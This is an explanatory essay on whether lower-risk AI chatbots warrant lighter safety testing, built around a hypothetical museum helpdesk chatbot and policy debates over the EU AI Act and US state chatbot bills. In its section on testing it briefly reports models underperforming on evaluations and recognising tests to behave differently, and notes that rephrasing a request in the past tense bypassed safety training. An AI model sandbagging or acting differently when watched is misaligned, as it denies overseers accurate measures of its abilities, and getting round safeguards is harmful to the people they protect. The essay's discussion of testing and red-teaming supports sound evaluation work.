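# Whether lower-risk AI chatbots should face lighter safety testing

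## What is being compared: chatbots, risk and safety testing

A generative AI chatbot converses with users, answering with text or other content that an AI model produces. Before release, and sometimes afterward, developers and outside bodies check what the chatbot can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. These checks take money, time and skilled people. Many laws and company policies therefore sort AI into risk tiers that determine which duties apply, and require less testing in the lower tiers. Chatbots are the usual example of a low-tier system. *Risk levels*, a guide to the European Union's AI Act by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, groups customer service chatbots with email spam filters and computer games among applications that face no rules or only a few, such as a duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

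Whether chatbots deserve that lighter treatment depends on what "chatbot", "low risk" and "light testing" mean, and people can easily argue past each other on all three. A fictional case helps to separate them. A museum wants a chatbot on its website to answer visitors' questions about opening hours, ticket prices, step-free entrances and what is on in the east wing. Rather than train its own AI, the museum rents access to a large AI company's general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. A contractor then adds written instructions to stick to museum business, a searchable folder of the museum's documents, a filter against abusive language, and a chat window. The chatbot cannot sell tickets, send email or browse the web. How much testing should it have to undergo before it goes live?

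### The model and the system

The museum's chatbot has two layers, a model and a system, and testing one does not test the other. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. It proposes defining a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture for running them. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other parts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web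 access and links to other applications.

Suppose the museum's contractor uses the same rented model to build a second chatbot for an online pharmacy. It answers questions about doses, remembers customers between visits and can place orders. The model's parameters are identical, but a wrong answer from the pharmacy's chatbot can put somebody in hospital, rather than just send them to the museum on a day it is closed.

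At least one court has also distinguished between an application and its underlying model. In the AlienChat case in China, which Sun and colleagues discuss, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the model because the components around the model had elicited the output.

Measurements support the same conclusion, though less strongly than the reasoning does. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) ran the same hostile prompts against two public-facing chatbots at Singapore's government technology agency. The responses differed notably, which they attributed to configuration and context. They do not state whether the chatbots shared a model, so a difference in models may also have contributed. They also cite experiments that changed one component at a time. Further training on harmless data weakened a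 model's safety behaviour, and adding document search or slightly editing the written instructions made some models less safe. The museum's contractor does no further training, but does add document search and written instructions.

Some faults do come from the underlying model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, and OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues note that the data may still have been embedded in the model. If the museum's rented model has a fault like this, so do its chatbot and every other product built on that model.

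### Risk and capability

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). It gives no formula for combining them, though multiplying the two is a common shortcut. Invented numbers show why both matter. If the museum's chatbot gives a wrong closing time in one conversation out of 200, the harm is frequent but trivial. A chatbot that mishandles one suicidal user in 50,000 conversations fails far less often but is far more dangerous.

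Capability, as distinct from risk, is what a model or system can do when someone competent prompts and equips it, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. Risk depends on capability but also on the users and the setting, so a more capable system can pose less risk than a less capable one.

A museum's visitor chatbot may well run on one of the most capable models on the market, one that can write working software and explain advanced chemistry. Its risk is still low, but only if its instructions and filter keep it to questions about things like the cloakroom. A charity might use a small, dated model for a night-time support line for distressed teenagers. That model could not write malware or plan anything complicated, and it would show no dangerous skills in testing, but it could still say something terrible to a fourteen-year-old. A regulator who looked only at capability would worry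 about the museum's chatbot and approve the charity's.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a regulator learns little about risk from an evaluation that ignores the model's context (who has access to it and what platform it is part of), because the model and its context together shape the risk.

### The kinds of safety testing

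Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, count both intrusion and resources as the burden of a test. Intrusion includes access to sensitive parts of a model or disruption to a live service. Resources are the effort to develop the test and the computing power, time and people to run it. Fixed question sets are generally the least burdensome tests and outside audits the most, though a large question set can easily take more resources than an afternoon of amateur attacks.

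A benchmark scores every system's answers to the same fixed set of questions. Goh and colleagues wrote 1,600 plain prompts and derived 33,600 harder ones by wrapping the plain ones in known attack templates. They scored each system by its share of safe responses. Such a test is easy to repeat, so it is good at catching a decline in safety between two versions of the same chatbot, but it is much less good at certifying that a chatbot is safe. Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that a poor score need not block a release, since a login requirement, for instance, may keep most attackers away.

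The scores themselves also have deeper problems. Multiple-choice formats let models reach right answers through shortcuts, and developers keep gaming and saturating new benchmarks, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records. A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer separates them. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. This result is especially relevant to chatbots because many organisations would want a helpdesk to sound warm.

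In **red-teaming**, people play the adversary and look for inputs that make the system misbehave. Unlike a question set, a red team can adapt to the system and follow up hints of weakness. The weaknesses it finds are real, but it is hard to know what it misses, because the results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they play and whether the model has tools. Automated attackers now find more weaknesses at lower cost on standard benchmarks, but Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, objects that they search only for harms that developers listed in advance. In a current open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), Gaikwad found harms in non-English prompts that English benchmarks missed. Such gaps could matter for a museum chatbot that serves foreign tourists.

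A second weakness is that red-teamers usually stop once the chatbot produces harmful content. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teaming reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search, so the extra harm from the chatbot usually goes unmeasured.

**Dangerous-capability evaluations** test whether a model has skills that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. Mougan and colleagues compare three that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval gives the model the code segments that contain planted flaws, and is cheap to run. BountyBench more closely matches security experts' working conditions and requires several connected systems. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws under highly realistic conditions, and appears to be the most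 expensive.

A model that fails even when shown the flawed code will probably fail under real conditions, but success on so easy a task is only a weak sign of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the same reasoning for biology, where a model that can answer questions cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a weapon. Failure is reassuring only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability, and that has become harder to assume. Models in some experiments have underperformed on evaluations, and some frontier systems can recognise a test and behave differently in it. In any case, this work belongs with the company that trained the model, because the museum would have little idea how to do it.

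**Safeguard tests** check whether a chatbot's refusals and filters hold when someone tries to get round them. They overlap with red-teaming in technique but have a narrower target. Quite crude tricks can work. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training. One successful attack proves that the safeguards have a gap, but even a hundred failed attacks don't rule one out, because an untried attack might work. These tests matter more for the museum's chatbot than their place in the ranking suggests, because the chatbot's low risk depends on its limits.

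In a user trial, testers observe real people using the system. This can reveal confusion, over-trust and odd requests that test authors did not anticipate. Bengio and colleagues report that, across more than 300,000 real interactions in one medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

Small trials are poor at finding rare harms. If 1,000 representative, independent conversations pass without a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a chatbot with 100,000 conversations a year would produce around 300 harmful ones. The legal concept of testing also has a gap, because the European Commission's list of definitions describes "testing in real-world conditions" as testing a system for its intended purpose. This leaves out unintended uses, such as a visitor telling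 a museum's chatbot about a divorce.

An audit is a formal review of whether a system or an organisation meets a standard. Companies can audit themselves, but outside audits have distinct value because developers have reasons to release quickly and know things about their training data and internal test results that nobody else does. An outside auditor with proper access can check whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run, but cannot make those tests better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still rates AI auditing as an immature field.

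### What "lighter" may mean

Lighter testing could mean fewer tests. The museum might run a question set and a short round of attacks but skip user trials, which would leave whole kinds of failure unexamined.

A regulator could instead ask for less burdensome tests of the same things, such as multiple-choice questions in place of long realistic tasks. This need not reduce safety. Mougan and colleagues take a standard from EU law under which a regulator should not require a burdensome evaluation where a less burdensome one is at least as effective. But researchers do not yet have good methods for deciding when two evaluations are equally effective, so someone has to make a judgement.

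Replacing outside review with self-assessment keeps the same tests but changes who vouches for the results. If a museum has nothing to hide but little expertise, dishonesty is probably less of a worry than not knowing what to look for.

Testing could instead move from before release to after it. The AI Act calls the collection and review of experience with a system in use "post-market monitoring". Monitoring covers real users and real questions, which no laboratory can match, but the first person to find a fault is then a member of the public. That seems acceptable when the fault is a wrong closing time, but it is hard to defend for the charity's night line.

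All of these also depend on whose testing gets lighter. Excusing the museum from dangerous-capability evaluations loses nothing if the model's developer has already done them well. But if the developer relies on the museum's tight limits and the museum relies on the developer's test results, nobody has tested the finished chatbot. Goh and colleagues state that tests of the finished application should complement the developer's own evaluations, not replace them.

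### How a system gets its tier

Regulators can assign a system to a risk tier based on its declared use, which the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The high-risk class in the AI Act works this way. The museum's chatbot would be near the lowest tier, because no one lists answering questions about tickets as a sensitive use.

Risk tiers can be based on capability, often estimated from the computing power used in training. A model that a museum rents for its chatbot may then be in the top tier, although the resulting duties fall mainly on the company that trained it.

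Risk tiers can also depend on what a chatbot does in conversation, whatever its label, and who is likely to use it. This approach would single out companion chatbots, which can keep up a social or emotional relationship with a user. It would probably leave a museum's helpdesk chatbot in a low tier, but someone would have to ask whether the chatbot remembers people between visits and how many of its users are children on school trips.

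## The argument for lighter testing, premise by premise

The museum and its contractor could defend a light round of testing with an argument in four premises:

1. The effort that goes into testing an AI system should match the harm that people can expect from it.
2. A chatbot in a controlled setting, with limits on its topics, users, tools or data or with people supervising it, has low expected harm.
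3. Whoever decides how much to test can know this before full testing.
4. It stays true after release.

Together, the four premises imply that the museum's chatbot needs only light testing, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any of them is false. For example, suppose the chatbot is harmless but nobody could have known that in advance. A museum that skipped the tests would have avoided harm only by luck, and the next museum to skip them might not.

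The usual objections attack different premises, so a good answer to one can leave another untouched.

| Objection | Premise under attack |
|---|---|
| Testing is worth most where people know least about the risk | 1: effort should match expected harm |
| Users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions | 2: a controlled setting keeps expected harm low |
| A visitor may bring a personal crisis to a ticket helpdesk | 2: a controlled setting keeps expected harm low |
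| A company that calls its own product low-risk may be mistaken or biased | 3: the low risk is knowable before full testing |
| A model may have skills that nobody has yet drawn out | 3: the low risk is knowable before full testing |
| The supplier may swap in a stronger model, or the museum may add a tool | 4: the risk stays low after release |

### What a test is worth

The case for premise 1 is mostly arithmetic. A test prevents harm only if the system has a serious flaw, the test finds it and somebody then fixes it. The expected benefit of a test is therefore:

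benefit = P(serious flaw) × P(test finds it) × loss avoided by fixing it

P stands for probability, and the second probability assumes that the flaw exists.

Some invented figures show how much the last term matters. Suppose a helpdesk chatbot has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, a thorough test has a 60% chance of finding it, and fixing it would avoid €50,000 of losses. The test is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × €50,000 = €1,500. For a mass-market assistant with the same two probabilities but so many users that a fix would avoid €50 million of losses, the same test is worth €1.5 million. If the test costs €200,000, it is worth running on the assistant but would lose €198,500 on the helpdesk chatbot. It would break even on the helpdesk chatbot only if fixing the flaw avoided about €6.7 million of losses.

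A benefit of €1,500 is still more than nothing. A €400 test with only a 30% chance of finding the flaw would be worth €750 to the helpdesk, so the museum should run it. The formula supports lighter testing for the museum, but not a complete exemption.

The loss in the formula has to include harm to everyone. A company that counts only its own refunds, lawsuits and bad press will leave out most of what a user suffers, and so will test too little. This is one reason to have a regulator set the amount of testing.

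The probability of finding the flaw is harder to estimate than the figure of 0.6 suggests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defends safety evaluations as informative but argues that a laboratory should work out which claims they can establish before it runs them. The calculation is simple for a test that samples ordinary conversations at random. If a flaw appears in a share r of conversations, n independent conversations reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A test needs 916 conversations to have a 60% chance of finding a flaw that appears once in 1,000. The same test has less than a 2% chance of finding one that appears once in 50,000.

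A red team that goes looking for the flaw should do better than random sampling, but nobody can say in advance by how much. The formula is therefore least reliable for rare, severe flaws, such as a terrible reply to a suicidal visitor. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* draws a parallel with early drug approvals, when the absence of bad reactions in small trials counted as evidence of safety. Larger, properly planned trials came only after failures such as thalidomide.

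The formula also gives a different answer when many small chatbots share a model. If 1,000 helpdesks rent the same model and each stands to lose €50,000 from the same flaw in it, together they stand to lose €50 million, so a €200,000 test of the model is worth as much as it was for the mass-market assistant. But no single helpdesk would pay for that test, because its own benefit would be only €1,500. Testing each helpdesk lightly therefore makes sense only if someone, ideally the model's developer, has tested the shared model much more heavily.

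### OpenAI's case to the European Union

In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper on the draft AI Act. The draft's wording could have put general-purpose systems in the high-risk class, which carried strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI wrote of its language model, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but acknowledged that customers could use its capabilities for high-risk purposes.

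Most of the white paper's support for this claim concerns control (premise 2). Customers accessed GPT-3 through an application programming interface, which lets outside software use a model running on the developer's machines. This allowed OpenAI to review who signed up, watch how they used the model and cut off repeat abusers. For example, OpenAI would not support a customer who wanted to use GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one who wanted it to suggest wording for a job advert, because that task is narrower and a person reviews the text before publication.

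OpenAI also made a good point about incentives. Under the draft, a provider could avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would reward providers for not looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. Because the exemption depends on continued checks, the proposal is more cautious than the sentence about GPT-3 suggests.

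The white paper gives less support to the claim that low risk lasts (premise 4). OpenAI wanted to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment, the formal check of a high-risk system against the Act's requirements, because a delay would leave users with the less safe version. That is reasonable for a filter update. But OpenAI also predicted that "currently unknown high risk use cases will continue to emerge", and asked for a quick way to add them to the Act's list. If that prediction is right, a low-risk rating can only be provisional.

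*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time investigation that drew on freedom of information requests, made the white paper public. OpenAI had a clear commercial interest in the outcome. According to the European Commission's record of a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI staff worried that more systems would be classed as high-risk by default. The text the European Parliament approved a year later did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it gave providers of powerful models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for an overview of its approach.

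OpenAI's own influence is difficult to isolate because others pushed in the same direction. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter rules. Industry bodies from France, Greece, Lithuania and the Czech Republic were among the signatories of BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint statement that called for rules aimed at high-risk uses. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the US government's warning that risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

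The American argument relied on the claim that suppliers of general-purpose AI may know little about how their customers use it. This is a fair reason not to hold the supplier responsible for every product, but it is also a serious problem for premise 3, because a supplier that cannot see the uses cannot know in advance that they are low-risk. OpenAI answered that it could see them through the interface. A supplier cannot do this when anyone can download its model and run it on their own machines.

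Other experts rejected the premise of low risk outright. More than 50 institutions and individuals signed AI Now Institute's *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded*, a 2023 policy brief which argued that the Act must not exempt general purpose AI.

### Think tanks and trade groups

In February 2023, the Center for Data Innovation criticised a proposal to put systems that generate complex text in a high-risk class "despite their low risk". It listed tools it considered harmless that the proposal would cover, including the writing aid Grammarly, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and a program that summarises briefs for litigators. It also pointed out that it is acceptable for an AI system to make things up for a novel but not for a scientific journal.

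The examples of the novel and the journal strongly support sorting AI by use, but only weakly support calling chatbots low-risk as a class, since the same chatbot can write for both. The list of harmless tools has a similar weakness, because a litigator who relies on a bad summary can damage a client's case.

The centre is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), according to ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* page. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list is recent and does not show who the donors were in 2023. It still gives readers reason to look for evidence behind the phrase "low risk", and the centre offered examples rather than measurements.

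By 2026 much of the argument had moved to American state legislatures, where trade groups were opposing bills on chatbot liability. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) describes one of them, Senate Bill 7263. The bill would bar a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional may give. Proprietors include any business that deploys a chatbot, but not outside developers that merely license the technology. If the museum were in New York, the bill would treat the museum as the proprietor and would not cover the large AI company.

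The App Association, which represents app developers, asked legislators to "preserve space for low-risk, informational uses that expand access". Its examples include a tenant who wants a lease clause in plain English and a parent who asks which symptoms should send a child with a rash to urgent care. The lease question looks low-risk for most tenants. The rash is a poor example, because a falsely reassuring answer could delay treatment for a dangerous infection.

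Other trade groups made similar points:

- The Consumer Technology Association, which represents over 1,200 companies, argued that the New York bill would hinder chatbots from giving basic information, according to Clark (2026), in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*.
- NetChoice (2026) told Minnesota legislators that a liability bill there would sweep in customer service tools and other "benign and beneficial technologies".
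- The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that another New York bill, aimed at advanced chatbots, would also catch AI tutors, language apps and research tools (CCIA (2026) does not dispute that the bill has a legitimate target).

These statements are about lawsuits and may not apply to testing. Of these groups, CCIA (2025) came closest to addressing testing when it opposed a draft of California's companion chatbot law, SB 243. It argued that repeated notices, age verification and audits for everyday tools would cost a good deal "without providing meaningful new protections". The claim may be right for a tool that helps people rehearse job interviews, but CCIA gave no evidence of what the audits would find.

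The groups' members would have to bear the costs they warn about, and one group, The App Association, may represent a narrower interest than its name suggests. Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple provided more than half of the association's 2020 sponsorship revenue. The association says it represents more than 5,000 companies.

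Colorado's legislature turned "low risk" into a list of exemptions in its 2026 chatbot law, which leaves out 12 categories of product, including customer service tools, chatbots inside search engines and products marketed for business productivity. Representative Sean Camacho, one of the law's sponsors, told NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) that it had to leave room for commercial uses, from insurance to theme parks. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, replied that the makers of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude could all argue that their products are exempt because they designed them mainly for developers or researchers. An anonymous source told NPR that Google had worked on the bill with the nonprofit that helped write it.

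Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) finds that the many state bills that follow California's model exempt customer service chatbots, and that another group of bills also exempts narrow-topic and business tools. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares six bills with similar wording, five of which exempt chatbots housed within another service. The exemptions mostly lift requirements to remind users that the chatbot isn't human and to have safeguards for suicidal users. The museum's chatbot would probably be exempt, and few chatbots have a better case for it. But a definition broad enough to exempt the museum's chatbot can also exempt a product that millions of teenagers talk to at night.

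The privacy group EPIC (2026) instead wrote a model bill "designed to cover all chatbots", because of recent lawsuits over alleged severe harm to adults as well as children. Those lawsuits are a good reason not to assume that a popular general assistant is safe, but they provide much less evidence about a helpdesk chatbot with no memory of its visitors. EPIC's approach would treat both kinds of chatbot alike.

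### What testing costs small firms and useful services

A €200,000 test would be a negligible expense for a large AI company but could end the museum's project. The formula doesn't account for the size of the organisation that pays. Mougan and colleagues argue that a regulator should weigh the burden of an evaluation against the provider's size and capacity, and should also consider how far the provider caused its own constraints. The regulator would therefore give little weight to the time pressure on a company that promised a launch date before it had planned any testing.

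The App Association expects broad liability to hit smaller firms first because they also have less money for lawyers. NetChoice predicts a "litigation tax", with small developers settling even baseless claims because a defence costs too much, though neither group gives a figure for these costs.

*Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the American public-interest group Public Knowledge, shares the industry's worry. It criticises a federal bill that would place most liability on AI developers. It argues that a company like OpenAI, then worth $500 billion, could absorb the occasional lawsuit but small open-source teams could not, so the bill might entrench the largest firms. This version of the argument carries more weight than the trade groups' because Public Knowledge wants companies held to account. But it still concerns lawsuits, whose cost nobody can cap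 in advance, whereas a regulator can set the price of a test quite precisely and can choose a low one.

Some of the burden comes from customers. In an article for the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, a software vendor's AI compliance lead complains that buyers send questionnaires holding low-risk tools to high-risk standards. The vendor's products suggest datasets to review or turn plain-language requests into database queries, and a person checks the output. The vendor could not meet some of the demands for documentation and formal assessment. It has a commercial interest in lighter demands, but the complaint shows that a low legal tier can reduce the burden only so far, because a museum's lawyers may insist on more than the law requires.

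Heavy requirements can also deprive the public of a useful service. The App Association points out that a tenant who gets a worrying notice and has no lawyer is often choosing between a chatbot and a mix of search results, forum posts and messages from friends. If an operator withdraws the chatbot, the tenant still has the problem. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie also sees a fair argument that operators would tightly restrict or abandon legal and health chatbots. For the museum, the loss might be that a wheelchair user can't quickly find the step-free entrance at ten in the evening. A complete calculation would add such losses to the price of the test, but it would also count the visitors who trust a confident wrong answer and never call the front desk.

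Exempting the developer of a general-purpose model can also raise costs for small firms. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from ALLAI, a responsible-AI organisation, that leaving general-purpose systems out of the AI Act could stifle innovation. For example, if nobody has tested the rented model, the museum's contractor must either pay to test it or take on a risk that it cannot measure.

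### Where scarce evaluators should go

A test whose benefits exceed its cost may still be a poor use of the testers' time. Suppose only one team can run the €200,000 test, and it has time for one system this month. If it tests the helpdesk, the public loses the €1.5 million benefit of testing the mass-market assistant, and that loss, rather than the team's fee, is the real cost of the choice.

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, so it chose models by the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* commits the institute to focusing on the most advanced capabilities. It adds that only governments can run certain national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Checking whether a museum's chatbot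 gives the right opening hours would waste such a team's expertise.

The argument is sound for specialists. But the people who can judge whether a model would help to build a weapon are rarely the people who should check how a chatbot answers a frightened teenager. A museum employee who spends an afternoon trying to upset the museum's chatbot uses none of the institute's resources. The most capable systems are also not always the most dangerous in use, as shown by the charity's night line, which runs on a dated model. Finally, an office that chooses which systems to test by their estimated risk needs that estimate before it tests them, which raises the issue discussed under premise 3 again.

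### When the risk itself is unknown

The figures so far depend on the museum knowing its possible losses. Often it won't, and a test may be most useful when it doesn't. Someone who already knows that a chatbot is safe learns little from another test, while a surprising result on a poorly understood one can change the decision to release it. On this view, testers who follow premise 1 misdirect their effort, because they focus on the systems that people already fear and neglect the unexamined ones.

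The formula can account for this objection if the estimated loss reflects the museum's own doubts. Suppose the museum is 95% sure that fixing a serious flaw would avoid a loss of only €50,000, but sees a 5% chance that children on school trips will confide in the chatbot, in which case a fix would avoid €10 million. The average loss avoided is then 0.95 × €50,000 + 0.05 × €10 million = €547,500, of which €500,000 comes from the 5% chance. With the same probabilities as before, the thorough test is worth about €16,400, or about eleven times the original €1,500.

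Premise 1 therefore holds only if "expected harm" includes uncertainty as well as known risks. A tier based only on the most likely outcome will require too little testing. Mougan and colleagues likewise ask that an evaluation reflect both the current estimate of a model's risk and confidence in that estimate. Where nobody has an estimate yet, they suggest using early signs such as the training data, whether anyone can download the model, and how many people it could reach.

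Even allowing for this uncertainty, the thorough test costs €200,000, far more than the €16,400 it is worth on average. A cheaper test that settles the main doubt may be enough. For perhaps €2,000, the museum could watch some school groups use a prototype. If the children only ask about dinosaurs, the museum can stop testing. If they start to confide in the chatbot, the possible loss is €10 million, and the thorough test is worth €300,000, or €100,000 more than it costs. This happens in one case out of 20, so the trial brings an average gain of €5,000 for a cost of €2,000, provided that it always detects the problem.

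The trial won't always detect the problem, and it has to do so 40% of the time to break even. If one pupil in 100 would confide in the chatbot, a trial with 50 pupils has about a 40% chance of detecting this. A trial with ten pupils has less than a 10% chance, and if none of them confides in the chatbot, the museum might well take that as proof that it is safe.

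## What a controlled setting controls

Premise 2 of the argument for lighter testing is the factual claim that the limits on a chatbot keep its expected harm low. This is probably true of the museum's chatbot, but people usually overestimate how much the instruction to stick to museum business reduces harm and underestimate how much the lack of tools does.

A control can lower expected harm through any of three quantities:

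expected harm per year = number of conversations × P(harm in a conversation) × average severity

The chatbot's reach is the number of conversations it has. Suppose the museum's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year, and one in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs a visitor €20. The expected harm is €2,000 a year. Halving any of the three quantities would halve the total, but few controls have much effect on all three.

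### Limits on topics

The museum limits its chatbot's topics mainly through written instructions, backed by a filter. This limit lowers the probability of harm, because the chatbot politely refuses most dangerous requests. It also lowers the severity, because a mistake about the cloakroom does less harm than a mistake about medicines.

In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, Ruani argues for narrow scope in healthcare. General chatbots answer questions on nearly any subject, even when it would be safer to refuse. In one case, ChatGPT recommended sodium bromide to a man who had asked for a substitute for table salt, and he was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. A purpose-built system can limit its scope and include safeguards against known dangers. Ruani offers cases rather than a measured comparison of broad and narrow systems, and still wants professionals to oversee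 the narrow ones' output.

A topic limit can fail because it is only a written instruction that the model usually follows. The rented model still has its knowledge of chemistry and medicine, and determined people can often get round instructions and filters. The museum can only find out how well its limit works by testing the finished chatbot.

To design their tests of two chatbots at Singapore's government technology agency, Goh and colleagues first listed what a government chatbot should not produce. The list included hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, but also political content and legal, financial or medical advice, because people may act on unqualified advice from a government chatbot. A museum would need its own list, which might include opinions on who rightfully owns a disputed statue.

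Each basic prompt targeted a single risk, and some were in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. The harder prompts work out to 21 disguised versions of each basic one. The testers sent every prompt to the whole application and looked only at its responses, as a user would. The test therefore covered each chatbot's instructions, document search and filters as well as its model.

A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, which served as a rough measure of safety. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A kind, sensible reply would pass an ordinary safety filter, but the company may not want its refund chatbot to respond to such messages. Counting refusals is a good way to check that a chatbot stays within its limits, but it is less suited to checking that the user is safe, since someone who tells a refund chatbot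 about self-harm probably needs at least a helpline number.

Goh and colleagues published no scores for the two chatbots, so we don't know how much their responses differed. The tests did reveal problems before release, which gave the developers time to fix them. Instructions and filters vary from one product to the next, so the museum can't rely on a good result from another museum that rents the same model.

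Free tools can run tests of this kind, so the museum could afford a smaller version. That version would still have gaps, since Goh and colleagues leave conversations of several turns and prompts in several languages to future work, and a museum's visitors will often have such conversations and write in different languages.

### Wrong answers on the right topic

Limiting a chatbot's topics does not prevent wrong answers to permitted questions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted it. Moffatt booked two flights and applied in time, but did not get the refund.

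In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another.

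Air Canada relied on two limits: the chatbot dealt only with the airline's own business, and customers could check its answers by following a link. The topic limit did not fail, because bereavement fares were within the chatbot's subject, and it kept the damage to a few hundred dollars. The check failed because Moffatt reasonably trusted the answer. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI.

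An employee who knew the fare rules could have caught the mistake before release by asking the chatbot about each rule, including the obvious question "Can I apply after I've travelled?", and comparing its answers with the policy pages. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The museum's chatbot could make the same kind of mistake about refunds or free entry for carers, and staff should be able to find most such errors in an afternoon with the ticket office's rulebook.

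Errors are more serious when the permitted topic is the law. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office announced a pilot chatbot to help business owners deal with the city government. Five months later, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot, part of the MyCity portal, had told employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could discriminate by source of income. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage and wrongly told shops they could refuse cash, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

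New York had assumed its chatbot would operate within several limits. A city spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the website labelled the chatbot as a beta product, restricted it to business-related content and encouraged users to double-check its answers. The city also intended the answers to come from its own web pages. None of these limits addressed the fault, which was that the chatbot gave wrong answers to the questions it was built to answer.

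A city lawyer could have caught these errors with a list of common questions about tips, wages and cash, but would have had to ask each one several times because the chatbot was inconsistent. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) says the auditors asked about a restaurant's rubbish and got a refusal, then repeated the question word for word and got a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the fault. Asking ten times reduces that chance to about 11%.

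The city's technology office told the auditors that it already did this kind of testing, and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether the test had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The office also claimed over 95% accuracy. The auditors recalculated the figure using all the questions people had asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Even a 5% error rate would mean about 110 wrong answers to the roughly 2,200 questions people asked in July and August.

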